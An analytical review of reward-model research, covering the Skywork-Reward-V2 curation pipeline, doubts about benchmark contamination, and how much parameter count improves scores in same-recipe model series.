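For V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, language models wrote the prompt, the answers or both. They designed the pipeline to extend a limited number of careful human judgments to these millions of pairs.

Language models first describe each pair in the smaller of two pools by recording the type of task, whether the better answer is a matter of fact or taste, how controversial the choice is, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. In a sample of 500 descriptions, human checkers agreed with the task type 96% of the time and with the fact-or-taste label 87% of the time.

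Human annotators then verify some of the pairs, producing what the researchers call gold pairs. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 gold pairs in total. They gave priority to factual, uncontroversial cases and discarded pairs they could not decide on.

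The next four steps form a loop, which the researchers ran eight times:

1. They train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled (silver pairs) and test it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, they search the unlabelled pool for similar pairs and retrieve more of them when the model did badly.
3. For each retrieved pair, they find similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them in a prompt as examples. Several language models then vote on which answer is better, with the two answers in random order.
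4. They add the newly labelled pairs to the training data and start again.

The number of pairs retrieved in the second step depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.3, it has ranked the pair wrongly, and the search returns eight similar pairs. At 0.6 the ranking is correct but the model's confidence is low, and the search returns four. At 0.95 the search returns one. The language models are therefore used mostly on the kinds of pair that the reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

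This loop produced about one million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, the researchers used two reward models instead of people: the best model from the loop and a gold reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if the gold reward model agreed with its original label and either the best model or the language-model judges also agreed. This left 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

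To check the filter, the researchers had people judge a sample of its decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. With the researchers' 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%. The new filter is much better, but if 14% of the labels it keeps are wrong by the team's own standard, 26 million pairs would include more than 3 million errors.

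### What changed when the data changed

The cleanest test of the data is a comparison between two Skywork models that started from the same 8-billion Llama 3.1 model and used the same loss. One trained on the cleaned 80,000 pairs and the other on the 26 million:

| Benchmark | 80,000 pairs | 26 million pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 3.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 12.3 |
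| PPE, preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 15.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 20.9 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 | 19.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 | 28.1 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 | 17.1 |
| Average | 69.1 | 85.8 | 16.7 |

The average gain is about four times the gap between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models in the earlier group of 24. Unlike the gain from the 80,000 pairs, it extends to all seven benchmarks. The result is similar for a smaller Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which averages 74.0 when trained on the V2 data. Another team's reward model, also built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, averages 65.8.

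The 1.7-billion-parameter V2 model beats INF-ORM, the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model, by 2.7 to 7.6 points on every benchmark except RewardBench and RewardBench 2, where it trails by 4.8 and 8.2. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), INF-ORM's developers trained it on the cleaned 80,000 Skywork pairs, with GPT-4o's ratings of how much better each chosen answer was. INF-ORM therefore leads only on the two benchmarks where those pairs helped most, and they helped little on the others.

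Modified losses again did little to improve scores. Several teams have built 27-billion-parameter models from Gemma 2 with new training objectives. One of these, LDL-Reward, scores 95.0 on RewardBench, against 94.3 for Skywork's plain model of the same size, but averages 71.0 over the seven benchmarks, against Skywork's 71.2. Another, QRM, scores 94.4 on RewardBench and averages 65.0 over the seven. Liu, Zeng and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family of models, so better objectives might still help elsewhere.

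### Which parts of the pipeline matter

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the pipeline, in experiments on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model they had started with. They then trained a separate model on each of 39 public preference datasets. The best averaged 69.4, the worst 44.8, and a model trained on all 39 datasets together reached only 68.9.

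Single datasets tended to help on benchmarks that resembled them. A set of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes gave the highest score of the 39 (69.4) on the preference half of PPE, which also consists of Chatbot Arena votes, but only 58.4 on RM-Bench. Combining the datasets did not combine their strengths, perhaps because their labels conflict. In the team's early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

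The most informative experiment compares the eight rounds of the loop with and without human guidance. In the version without it, the best reward model and the language models filtered the same pairs, but the language models saw no gold examples:

| Treatment of the pairs | Average score at the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
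| Filtering and label reversal without human guidance | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering and label reversal with human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points when the pipeline only discarded pairs, and 8.5 when it also reversed labels judged to be wrong. The paper's headline comparison, 83 against 74 to 75, includes the reversed labels. Reversing labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, presumably because language models working alone often reverse the wrong ones. These gains cannot come from having more data, because the filtered sets are smaller than the uncurated ones.

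In another experiment, the same annotators labelled three comparable subsets under different conditions, and the researchers added each set of labels to a seed model that averaged 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 with the descriptions and guidelines written by language models, and to 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models as assistants. Models trained on the three subsets before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large for that.

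These results are good evidence that checking the labels carefully matters and that unaided human labelling is not enough. But they come from one team and mostly from single training runs. The paper also does not test the full pipeline with parts removed, because each round depends on the one before and annotation takes months.

### Possible contamination of the V2 data

V2's gains were so large that some researchers doubted them. The most detailed criticism is a July 2025 blog post by Zhilin Wang, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Wang was also the lead author of the paper behind Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, one of the two 70-billion-parameter models that V2 overtook. He found it implausible that one model would lead on seven weakly correlated benchmarks. Skywork had not released the V2 training data and had no plans to do so, and all the benchmarks except RewardBench 2 had been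 public since October 2024.

The V2 paper describes two checks for overlap. The researchers first removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts, and used a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to separate real overlaps from common phrases. It classified none of the new matches as contamination.

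Searches of this kind find copies but can miss paraphrases. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name the city that serves as Australia's capital" mean the same thing but share no five-word sequence. Wang also notes that the search can miss a multiple-choice question if its options are shuffled. The team audited its own data, and nobody outside the team can repeat the audit without that data.

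Wang therefore tested the finished models. Prompts in the knowledge section of JudgeBench end with an instruction to write the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in KKKKK. The instruction doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so removing it and the repeated letters should leave the scores unchanged unless a model has learned the format of the test.

| Model (all 8 billion parameters) | Original score | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
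|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3, 26 million pairs | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward, original 80,000 pairs | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, cleaned 80,000 pairs | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40-million model was an experimental release whose extra training pairs came from the discarded pool with their labels reversed. It lost 21 of the section's 154 pairs, while the others lost between 7 and 9. Wang calls this possible but not definitive evidence of overfitting, and it applies mainly to the 40-million model. The 26-million model lost no more pairs than the 2024 models, and it still led them by 16 to 17 points after the change.

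RewardBench 2 provides another check on contamination because it came out about a month before the V2 models, which left little time for its prompts to spread into public preference data. The model trained on 26 million pairs scored 12.3 points higher there than its predecessor. That gain was smaller than on five of the other six benchmarks, but it was three times the average gap between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Contamination could have inflated scores on the older benchmarks without explaining the whole gain.

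The researchers also compared the models with unpublished human judgments. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter V2 model. A private test set avoids public leaks, but the same team built it, and its annotators may have followed the same guidelines as those who labelled the training data. Wang also objected that the paper did not train policies with the new models. The current version does, and policies trained with V2 models did better than those trained with the 2024 models.

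Wang's last suspicion was about the starting model. Two 8-billion-parameter V2 models were trained on identical data, but the one built on Llama 3.1 scores 92.8 on RM-Bench and the one built on Qwen3 scores 82.6, even though Qwen3 is newer. Wang suggested that the preference data and something Llama had already seen might together have caused contamination. Nobody has tested this, and the V2 paper does not explain the gap. The ten-point difference means that curation alone does not determine the score.

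### Quantity and the size of the labelling models

The V2 dataset is about 325 times the size of the 2024 one, so the 16.7-point gain combines the effects of better labels and far more of them. The researchers respond that a small part of the data is enough. When they trained on the version with 16 million pairs, their 8-billion-parameter model passed the average score of the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model after seeing only 1.8% of the pairs, or about 290,000.

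That figure comes from a checkpoint early in one long training run and is an average over six benchmarks, which do not include RewardBench 2. On those six, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 pairs averages 68.7, the 70-billion model 73.3 and the finished V2 model 86.1. A few hundred thousand curated pairs were therefore enough to overtake the 70-billion model, but most of the total gain probably came from the millions that followed. The 290,000 pairs also depended on months of human annotation, which was used to train the reward models that selected them.

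In 2024 the team summed up its results as quality over quantity. The V2 results fit a slightly different rule, in which more data helps only once the labels are reliable.

Data curation also depends on large models, because they helped label the data. The judges in the V2 pipeline included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and, in the last stage, Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that the judges' combined votes averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 85.8 of the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated data.

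The judges beat the small model on benchmarks where answers can be right or wrong, scoring 89.6 to 83.4 on the correctness half of PPE and 87.8 to 80.0 on JudgeBench. The small model was ahead on the other five benchmarks, including RM-Bench, where it scored 92.8 to the judges' 89.0. It had learned from human-verified pairs as well as from the judges, and the loop without human guidance stopped improving near 74. An 8-billion-parameter reward model can match a group of much larger models with far less compute per answer, but training this one took both those models and months of human work.

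## The view that size matters when the recipe is held fixed

Better training data raised the average score of one 8-billion-parameter reward model by 16.7 points, but that comparison doesn't show how much a larger model would have improved the score. Leaderboard rankings don't isolate the effect of size either, because the entries also differ in training data, starting model and training settings. The evidence that size matters therefore comes from same-recipe series, in which one team trains reward models of several sizes on the same data in the same way. In almost all of these series, the larger models score higher, but the gains are modest and shrink as the models get larger.

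### How mixed comparisons hide the effect of size

Suppose that a reward model's benchmark score is the sum of three parts:

$$S = b\,\log_2 n + q + e$$

Here n is the parameter count, b is the gain from each doubling of it, q is the contribution of everything else (data, starting model, training settings) and e is chance. The difference between two models is then

$$S_1 - S_2 = b\,\log_2\frac{n_1}{n_2} + (q_1 - q_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

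A leaderboard shows only the total score, not the separate contributions of recipe (q) and size. If two models share a recipe, their q terms roughly cancel, and dividing the difference in their scores by the number of doublings in parameter count gives an estimate of b, the gain per doubling. If their recipes differ, a small model with a high q can match a much larger one even though b is positive.

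Four reward models that Malik and colleagues trained show how misleading a mixed comparison can be. All four learned from the same mixture, which combines the 270,000 Tülu pairs with Skywork's selected 80,000. Two of them started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models. The other two started from Tülu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 models with its own instruction tuning. Their RewardBench 2 scores were:

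| Starting model | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 68.2 | 72.2 |

Along each row, where only size changes, the larger model scores 3.3 or 4.0 points higher. Comparing only the small Llama model with the large Tülu model would suggest that greater size lowers the score by 0.6 points, while comparing only the other two would suggest that it raises the score by 7.9. On a real leaderboard the training data differ too, so the error can be larger.

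A trend line fitted to a whole leaderboard has the same problem. Its slope is

$$b + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\log_2 n,\; q)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log_2 n)}$$

The second term is zero only if models of different sizes have, on average, equally good data and starting points. The small Skywork-Reward-V2 models are well trained, which makes the term negative, so adding them to the 24 earlier models removed the correlation between size and score.

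Even when the recipe is fixed, a 70-billion-parameter starting model is better at most tasks than an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family before reward training begins. Malik and colleagues expected their larger reward models to do better for this reason. A same-recipe series therefore measures the benefit of starting from a larger and more capable model in one family, and cannot separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of the starting model's ability.

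### Two early series with opposite results

The first same-recipe comparisons on a public leaderboard date from 2024, when Lambert and colleagues scored two groups of chat models. Each group had models of three sizes trained on the same datasets. Both groups are DPO models, so their scores are implicit rewards.

| RewardBench section | Tülu 2, 7 billion | Tülu 2, 13 billion | Tülu 2, 70 billion | Qwen1.5-Chat, 7 billion | Qwen1.5-Chat, 14 billion | Qwen1.5-Chat, 72 billion |
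|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.5 | 95.8 | 97.5 | 53.6 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| Chat Hard | 56.1 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 | 66.0 |
| Safety | 73.3 | 78.2 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Reasoning | 71.8 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 85.5 |
| Prior Sets | 47.7 | 49.5 | 52.8 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 42.3 |
| Final score | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 68.2 |

The Tülu 2 models gain 4.4 points over 3.3 doublings of parameter count, or 1.3 points per doubling. More than half of that gain comes from Safety, which rises by 10.6 points. Chat can contribute little because the 7-billion-parameter model already scores 97.5 there.

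The Qwen models do not improve with size. The largest has the lowest final score, and on Reasoning the scores fall from 90.4 to 85.5 as the models grow. Lambert and colleagues think this is probably because the benchmark's answers differ too much from what these models saw in training. The Chat scores fit this explanation, since the Qwen models get between 53.6 and 62.3 on that easy section, not far above guessing, while every Tülu 2 model exceeds 95. The Qwen series is therefore weak evidence on either side, because an implicit reward that can barely separate good answers from bad ones on an easy section is a poor way to measure the effect of size.

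The Tülu series isn't strong evidence either, because it is only one family and developers train DPO models to write answers, not to score them. Reward models trained to score answers are a better test.

### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the standard Bradley-Terry loss while building RewardBench 2. They varied the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (one to three), and reported the best result for each combination of starting model and data. The two pairs trained on the combined data break down by domain as follows:

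| Domain | Llama, 8 billion | Llama, 70 billion | Change | Tülu, 8 billion | Tülu, 70 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 81.3 | +7.0 | 73.3 | 80.8 | +7.5 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 44.4 | 41.9 | −2.5 | 38.8 | 36.9 | −1.9 |
| Math | 61.7 | 69.9 | +8.2 | 57.9 | 67.8 | +9.9 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 | −1.2 | 89.8 | 86.9 | −2.9 |
| Focus | 90.7 | 86.5 | −4.2 | 88.9 | 77.8 | −11.1 |
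| Ties | 76.4 | 88.3 | +11.9 | 60.6 | 83.1 | +22.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 | +3.3 | 68.2 | 72.2 | +4.0 |

In both pairs, the larger model is better at spotting factual errors, judging mathematics and handling questions with several right answers, while the smaller one is better on Focus and slightly better on Safety and on precise instructions. Some of the larger model's losses are tiny. Its 2.5-point loss on precise instructions, for example, is four prompts out of 160. The loss on Focus in the Tülu pair is about 55 prompts out of 495, which is harder to dismiss.

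The averages depend heavily on Ties, which has only 102 prompts but the same weight as every other domain. It accounts for 62% of the Llama pair's net gain and 94% of the Tülu pair's. Over the other five domains, the 70-billion Llama model leads by only 1.5 points on average, and the 70-billion Tülu model by 0.3. The larger reward models are clearly better in three domains and somewhat worse in the other three, so the size of their overall lead depends on the designers' decision to weight the domains equally.

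A larger model may recognise more of the right answers in Ties, but Malik and colleagues did not investigate why the difference is so large.

They also trained the Tülu pair on the Tülu preference data alone, without the Skywork pairs. This allows a comparison of what size adds with what data adds:

| Training data for the Tülu models | 8 billion | 70 billion | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu pairs only | 63.5 | 66.2 | 2.7 |
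| Tülu and Skywork pairs | 68.2 | 72.2 | 4.0 |
| Gain from the added pairs | 4.7 | 6.0 | |

The domain pattern is nearly the same with the Tülu data alone. Scores rise with size on Factuality (+5.3), Math (+3.3) and Ties (+17.0), and fall on Focus (−8.1) and precise instructions (−3.1). Only Safety changes direction, rising by 2.0 instead of falling. Without Ties, the larger model would have no average lead.

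Adding about 80,000 pairs improved the small model more than increasing its parameter count nearly ninefold did, and it raised the training cost by roughly 30% rather than tenfold or more. The added pairs helped the large model even more than the small one, which suggests that better data and greater size work together. However, the gain from size was only 1.3 points larger with the added pairs than without them, and both gains come from the best of several runs.

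The team's tuning probably makes the gains from size look smaller than they are. The team did most of its search for good training settings on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu SFT model and ran only the best settings on the 70-billion-parameter models, which may need different ones. Reporting the best of many runs also favors the small model, because it had more runs. With equal tuning, the gap might be somewhat wider than 3 or 4 points.

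### From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

The V2 series from Liu, Zeng and colleagues is the most systematic set of small models. Every model was trained on the same 26 million curated pairs with the same loss, and each has an average score over seven benchmarks instead of a score on just one.

To compare steps of different lengths, the gain in score can be divided by the number of doublings between the two sizes. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters is a factor of 13.3, or 3.74 doublings, so the Qwen3 series, which rises from 70.9 to 79.3, gains 8.4 / 3.74, or about 2.2 points per doubling. The individual steps are:

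| Starting models and sizes in billions | Average scores | Doublings | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 1.7 | 70.9 to 75.2 | 1.50 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 to 4 | 75.2 to 77.8 | 1.23 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 to 8 | 77.8 to 79.3 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama, 1 to 3 | 72.3 to 77.1 | 1.58 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama, 3 to 8 | 77.1 to 85.8 | 1.42 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

The Qwen3 series has three steps up in size, each measured on seven benchmarks. Scores rise in 20 of these 21 comparisons. The exception is on JudgeBench, where the 4-billion-parameter model does worse than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. A pattern this consistent would be very unlikely if size made no difference.

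Each doubling in size adds less to the score than the one before. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since scores cannot go above 100, but the percentage drop in the error rate also shrinks, from about 10% per doubling in the first step to 9% in the second and 7% in the third.

The last step in the Llama series is by far its steepest, which seems to contradict this, but that step is hard to attribute to size. The 1- and 3-billion models started from Llama 3.2, while the 8-billion model started from Llama 3.1. The Qwen3 series also gives reason for doubt. Interpolating between its scores gives 73.0 at 1 billion parameters and 76.9 at 3 billion, within a point of the Llama models' scores. At 8 billion, however, the Llama model scores 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 model. Both have the same parameter count and training data, so size cannot explain the difference. Whatever caused it, possibly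 the contamination that Zhilin Wang suspected, has inflated the Llama series' overall figure of 4.5 points per doubling, so the Qwen3 figure of 2.2 is safer to use.

Greater size also made the V2 models less sensitive to style. On the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, the Qwen3 models score 54.8, 59.7, 67.9 and 70.1, from smallest to largest. They all score between 90 and 93 on the Easy comparisons, so the gap between Easy and Hard narrows from 35.5 to 21.8 points.

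On RewardBench 2, the Qwen3 models again gain most on Ties, from 34.0 to 72.9, and Factuality, from 58.2 to 79.8. Both domains also improved in the pairs from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Focus scores rise from 79.4 to 96.6 between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and then stop improving, so a larger model can gain almost nothing there over a small one with suitable training data.

### Series that seem to contradict the view

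Published series from other developers look less tidy. The clearest case is InternLM2-Reward, a family of three reward models whose developers trained them on 2.4 million private preference pairs in English and Chinese. In the benchmark table that Liu, Zeng and colleagues compiled, they score as follows:

| Benchmark | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.0 | 87.6 | 90.2 |
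| RewardBench 2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 56.3 |
| PPE, preference | 57.3 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 53.6 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| RMB | 54.2 | 67.1 | 62.9 |
| RM-Bench | 66.2 | 67.1 | 72.1 |
| JudgeBench | 59.0 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| Average | 58.8 | 65.2 | 67.1 |

Scores rise with each increase in model size on five benchmarks. On the preference half of PPE and on RMB, the 20-billion model scores 1.1 and 4.2 points below the 7-billion one, though still well above the 1.8-billion one. Both measure agreement with preferences, which come from Chatbot Arena users in PPE and from GPT-4's ratings in RMB. Four of the other five benchmarks consist largely of answers that can be checked as right or wrong, and the fifth, the original RewardBench, mixes correctness and preference. A larger model may judge correctness better without agreeing more with a particular group's taste, but this cannot be a general rule,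 because the V2 series improves with size on both preference benchmarks.

Averaged over all seven benchmarks, InternLM2 gains 3.3 points per doubling of parameter count from 1.8 to 7 billion, and 1.3 points per doubling from 7 to 20 billion. The inversions on PPE preference and RMB slow the rise in the average but don't reverse it.

Skywork's 2024 reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, seem to be stronger evidence against this view. When trained on the original pairs, the larger model averages 70.5 and the smaller 70.1, but the larger scores lower on three of the seven benchmarks: RM-Bench by 3.3 points, PPE preference by 1.8 and PPE correctness by 0.2. When trained on the cleaned pairs, the larger model averages 71.2 and the smaller 69.1, and the larger scores lower only on PPE correctness, by 0.6.

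These comparisons hold the data fixed but not the starting model, since the 8-billion-parameter model started from Llama 3.1 and the 27-billion-parameter one from Gemma 2. Their ranking on RM-Bench also reversed after the cleaning removed just under 5,000 pairs. The small model's score fell from 71.8 to 64.7, while the large model's fell from 68.5 to 67.6. This suggests that single runs at each size can't settle which of the two is better.

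The largest inversion is among the QRM models, which also start from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma version averages 65.0, and the better of the two 8-billion Llama versions averages 69.5. Among the GRM models, from another developer, the larger model scores higher, with 69.1 for an 8-billion Llama 3 model and 66.3 for a 2-billion Gemma 2 model. A comparison across families can therefore favour either size, as the two diagonals in the RewardBench 2 example did.

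### One dataset and one family at three sizes

Isolating the effect of size requires reward models of several sizes from one family, trained on one dataset. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained such a set, without reweighting the data, as baselines for their reweighting experiments. They used Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and also Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. They trained on Skywork's cleaned pairs, minus about 2,500 in which truncation had made both answers identical. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which was not done for any other series here.

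| Starting model | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 85.8 | 67.2 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 87.7 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.2 | 71.5 | 46.6 | 68.1 | 77.9 |

Within the Gemma 2 family, scores rise with size in every column. From 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gain per doubling is 0.7 points on RM-Bench and 2.1 on RewardBench 2. The standard deviation between training runs at the same size is 0.3 to 0.8 points on these two overall scores, so the 2.0-point gain from 9 to 27 billion on RewardBench 2 is unlikely to come from variation between runs. The 0.8-point gain on RM-Bench over the same range is less certain. Neither comparison accounts for the uncertainty from the limited number of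 test items.

The Llama row helps to explain the Skywork inversion. On identical data, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model beats the smaller Gemma 2 model on RM-Bench by 0.8 points but loses to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.4. The Llama model and the smaller Gemma 2 model are almost the same size, so starting from Llama adds 1.2 points here, enough to hide the effect of tripling the parameter count.

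These baselines also show how much a team's methods matter. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 71.8 on RewardBench 2, while the one that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained on nearly the same pairs scores 77.9. The two teams' 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models score 75.3 and 79.4, respectively. Differences in training or evaluation between the teams therefore account for 4 to 6 points, at least twice the gain from 9 to 27 billion parameters, so same-recipe comparisons only work within a single team's experiments.

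The gain from size also seems to depend on the data. Going from 2 to 27 billion parameters in this series and from 0.6 to 8 billion in the V2 Qwen3 series are both about 3.7 doublings. On the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, the Gemma 2 models gained 2.8 points and stayed below the 50% expected from guessing, while the V2 models gained 15.3 points and reached 70.1%. A larger model evidently picks up the style bias in Skywork's 2024 pairs about as readily as a small one. The V2 pairs may contain less of this bias, which would leave more for a larger model to learn. This is a conjecture, because the two series also differ in starting model and size range, but it agrees with the results for the Tülu models, which gained more from size on the better data mixture.

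### How the gain shrinks as models grow

RewardBench 2 is the one benchmark that all the scalar same-recipe series share. Putting their steps in order of starting size gives a picture of what a doubling adds at different scales:

| Series | Step in billions of parameters | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| V2, Llama | 1 to 3 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
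| V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 to 4 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 to 7 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 to 9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| V2, Llama | 3 to 8 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 4 to 8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| InternLM2 | 7 to 20 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 to 70 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 8 to 70 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 to 27 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Moving to a larger model adds 2.7 to 7.3 points per doubling of parameter count when the smaller model has fewer than 4 billion parameters, and 1.1 to 1.9 points when it has 7 billion or more. These figures come from four teams that used different data and starting models, so the slowdown is more credible than if it appeared in only one series. The causes are less clear. Larger starting models may have less left to learn from preference pairs, or the benchmark may have fewer items left that extra ability can help with.

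The leaderboard puzzle mostly concerns how models of 8 billion parameters compare with models of 27 to 70 billion, the range where each doubling adds least. Among the 24 earlier models, the seven-benchmark average rose by 1.4 points per doubling, without controlling for recipe. It rose by 2.4 points per doubling in the InternLM2 series and 2.2 in the V2 Qwen3 series. Comparing models with different recipes therefore seems to hide part of the effect of size, although these two series also lean towards small models, where each doubling adds more.

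### What size leaves unexplained

Same-recipe series explain why a leaderboard can show little connection between size and score even though size helps, but not why the best small models are so far ahead. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 3.3 or 4.0 points on RewardBench 2. On the same benchmark, replacing the 80,000 Skywork pairs with the 26 million curated ones added 12.3 points to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. At 1.1 to 1.3 points per doubling, matching that gain through size alone would take a model roughly 800 to 3,000 times larger. This extrapolation is only an illustration of how much larger the effect of the data was.

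The equation for the difference between two models gives a rough estimate of how much the other factors contributed. The best earlier 70-billion model is 5.4 doublings larger than the 1.7-billion V2 model. At 1.1 to 2.2 points per doubling, it should therefore lead by 6 to 12 points on the seven-benchmark average. It trails by 1.4, so the small model's data, starting model and training would have to contribute about 7 to 13 points together. That is plausible, given that the new data added 16.7 points at 8 billion.

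A positive effect of size is therefore compatible with the success of small models. The developer with the strongest data stopped at 8 billion parameters, and the size advantage of the larger models on the leaderboards was too small to make up for their weaker data. The evidence is also limited for the largest models, because none of these series goes beyond 72 billion parameters and the published tables include no smaller counterpart to the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model.

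## The view that the benchmarks cannot register what size adds

Above 8 billion parameters, each doubling of size adds only a point or two to a reward model's score, and the benchmarks may be too imprecise to detect a gain that small. Scores on the oldest benchmark are bunched near the top, and most of the leading models are closely related. Scores on some benchmarks depend on stylistic preference as well as sound judgment, and some test sets are so small that chance affects the results. These problems are all real to some degree, but they explain less of the tie between small and large models than one might expect.

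### Crowding at the top of RewardBench

Of the 24 earlier open models in the Skywork table, 11 look roughly tied on RewardBench, with scores between 92.5 and 95.1. Five of them have 8 billion parameters, four have 27 billion and two have 70 billion.

The crowding matters more because a higher RewardBench score does not reliably mean a better reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 open models against the average of seven newer benchmark scores. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the newer scores sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in policy training.

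Splitting the 24 models into the 11 that score above 92 and the 13 that score below shows where the gains went:

| Group | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of the other five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models above 92 | 93.7 | 74.0 | 64.4 |
| 13 models below 92 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 63.4 |

The leaders are nearly 8 points ahead on RewardBench and 16 points ahead on its successor, but only about one point ahead on the other benchmarks. Developers' improvements between the two groups helped mainly on the kind of question that the RewardBench team writes.

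The leaders also score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, a drop that Malik and colleagues report for existing models in general. The drop is weak evidence that developers had fitted their models to the first version. Switching from two answers to four would by itself lower an accuracy of 93.7% to 82% if errors were independent, so the new format could account for up to about 11 of the 20 points. If the leaders had merely learned the old test, they should also have fallen further than the rest, but the 13 weaker models lost 28 points. The uneven gains in the table are better evidence of fitting, though to a style of question and not to particular items.

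Crowding has not hidden the effect of size altogether. These are the same 11 leaders, grouped by size:

| Parameters (billions) | Models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 92.9 | 72.0 |
| 27 | 4 | 94.4 | 75.1 |
| 70 | 2 | 94.5 | 76.6 |

On RewardBench, all six larger models score higher than all five 8-billion-parameter models. Their average lead is 1.5 points, compared with 3.5 on RewardBench 2, so the older test does narrow the gap. But a point matters more near the top of the scale, because fewer errors remain. The larger models get 5.6% of the test wrong, about a fifth fewer errors than the 8-billion-parameter models, which get 7.1% wrong. The advantage of size is clearer in error rates than in percentages correct, where the two groups look tied.

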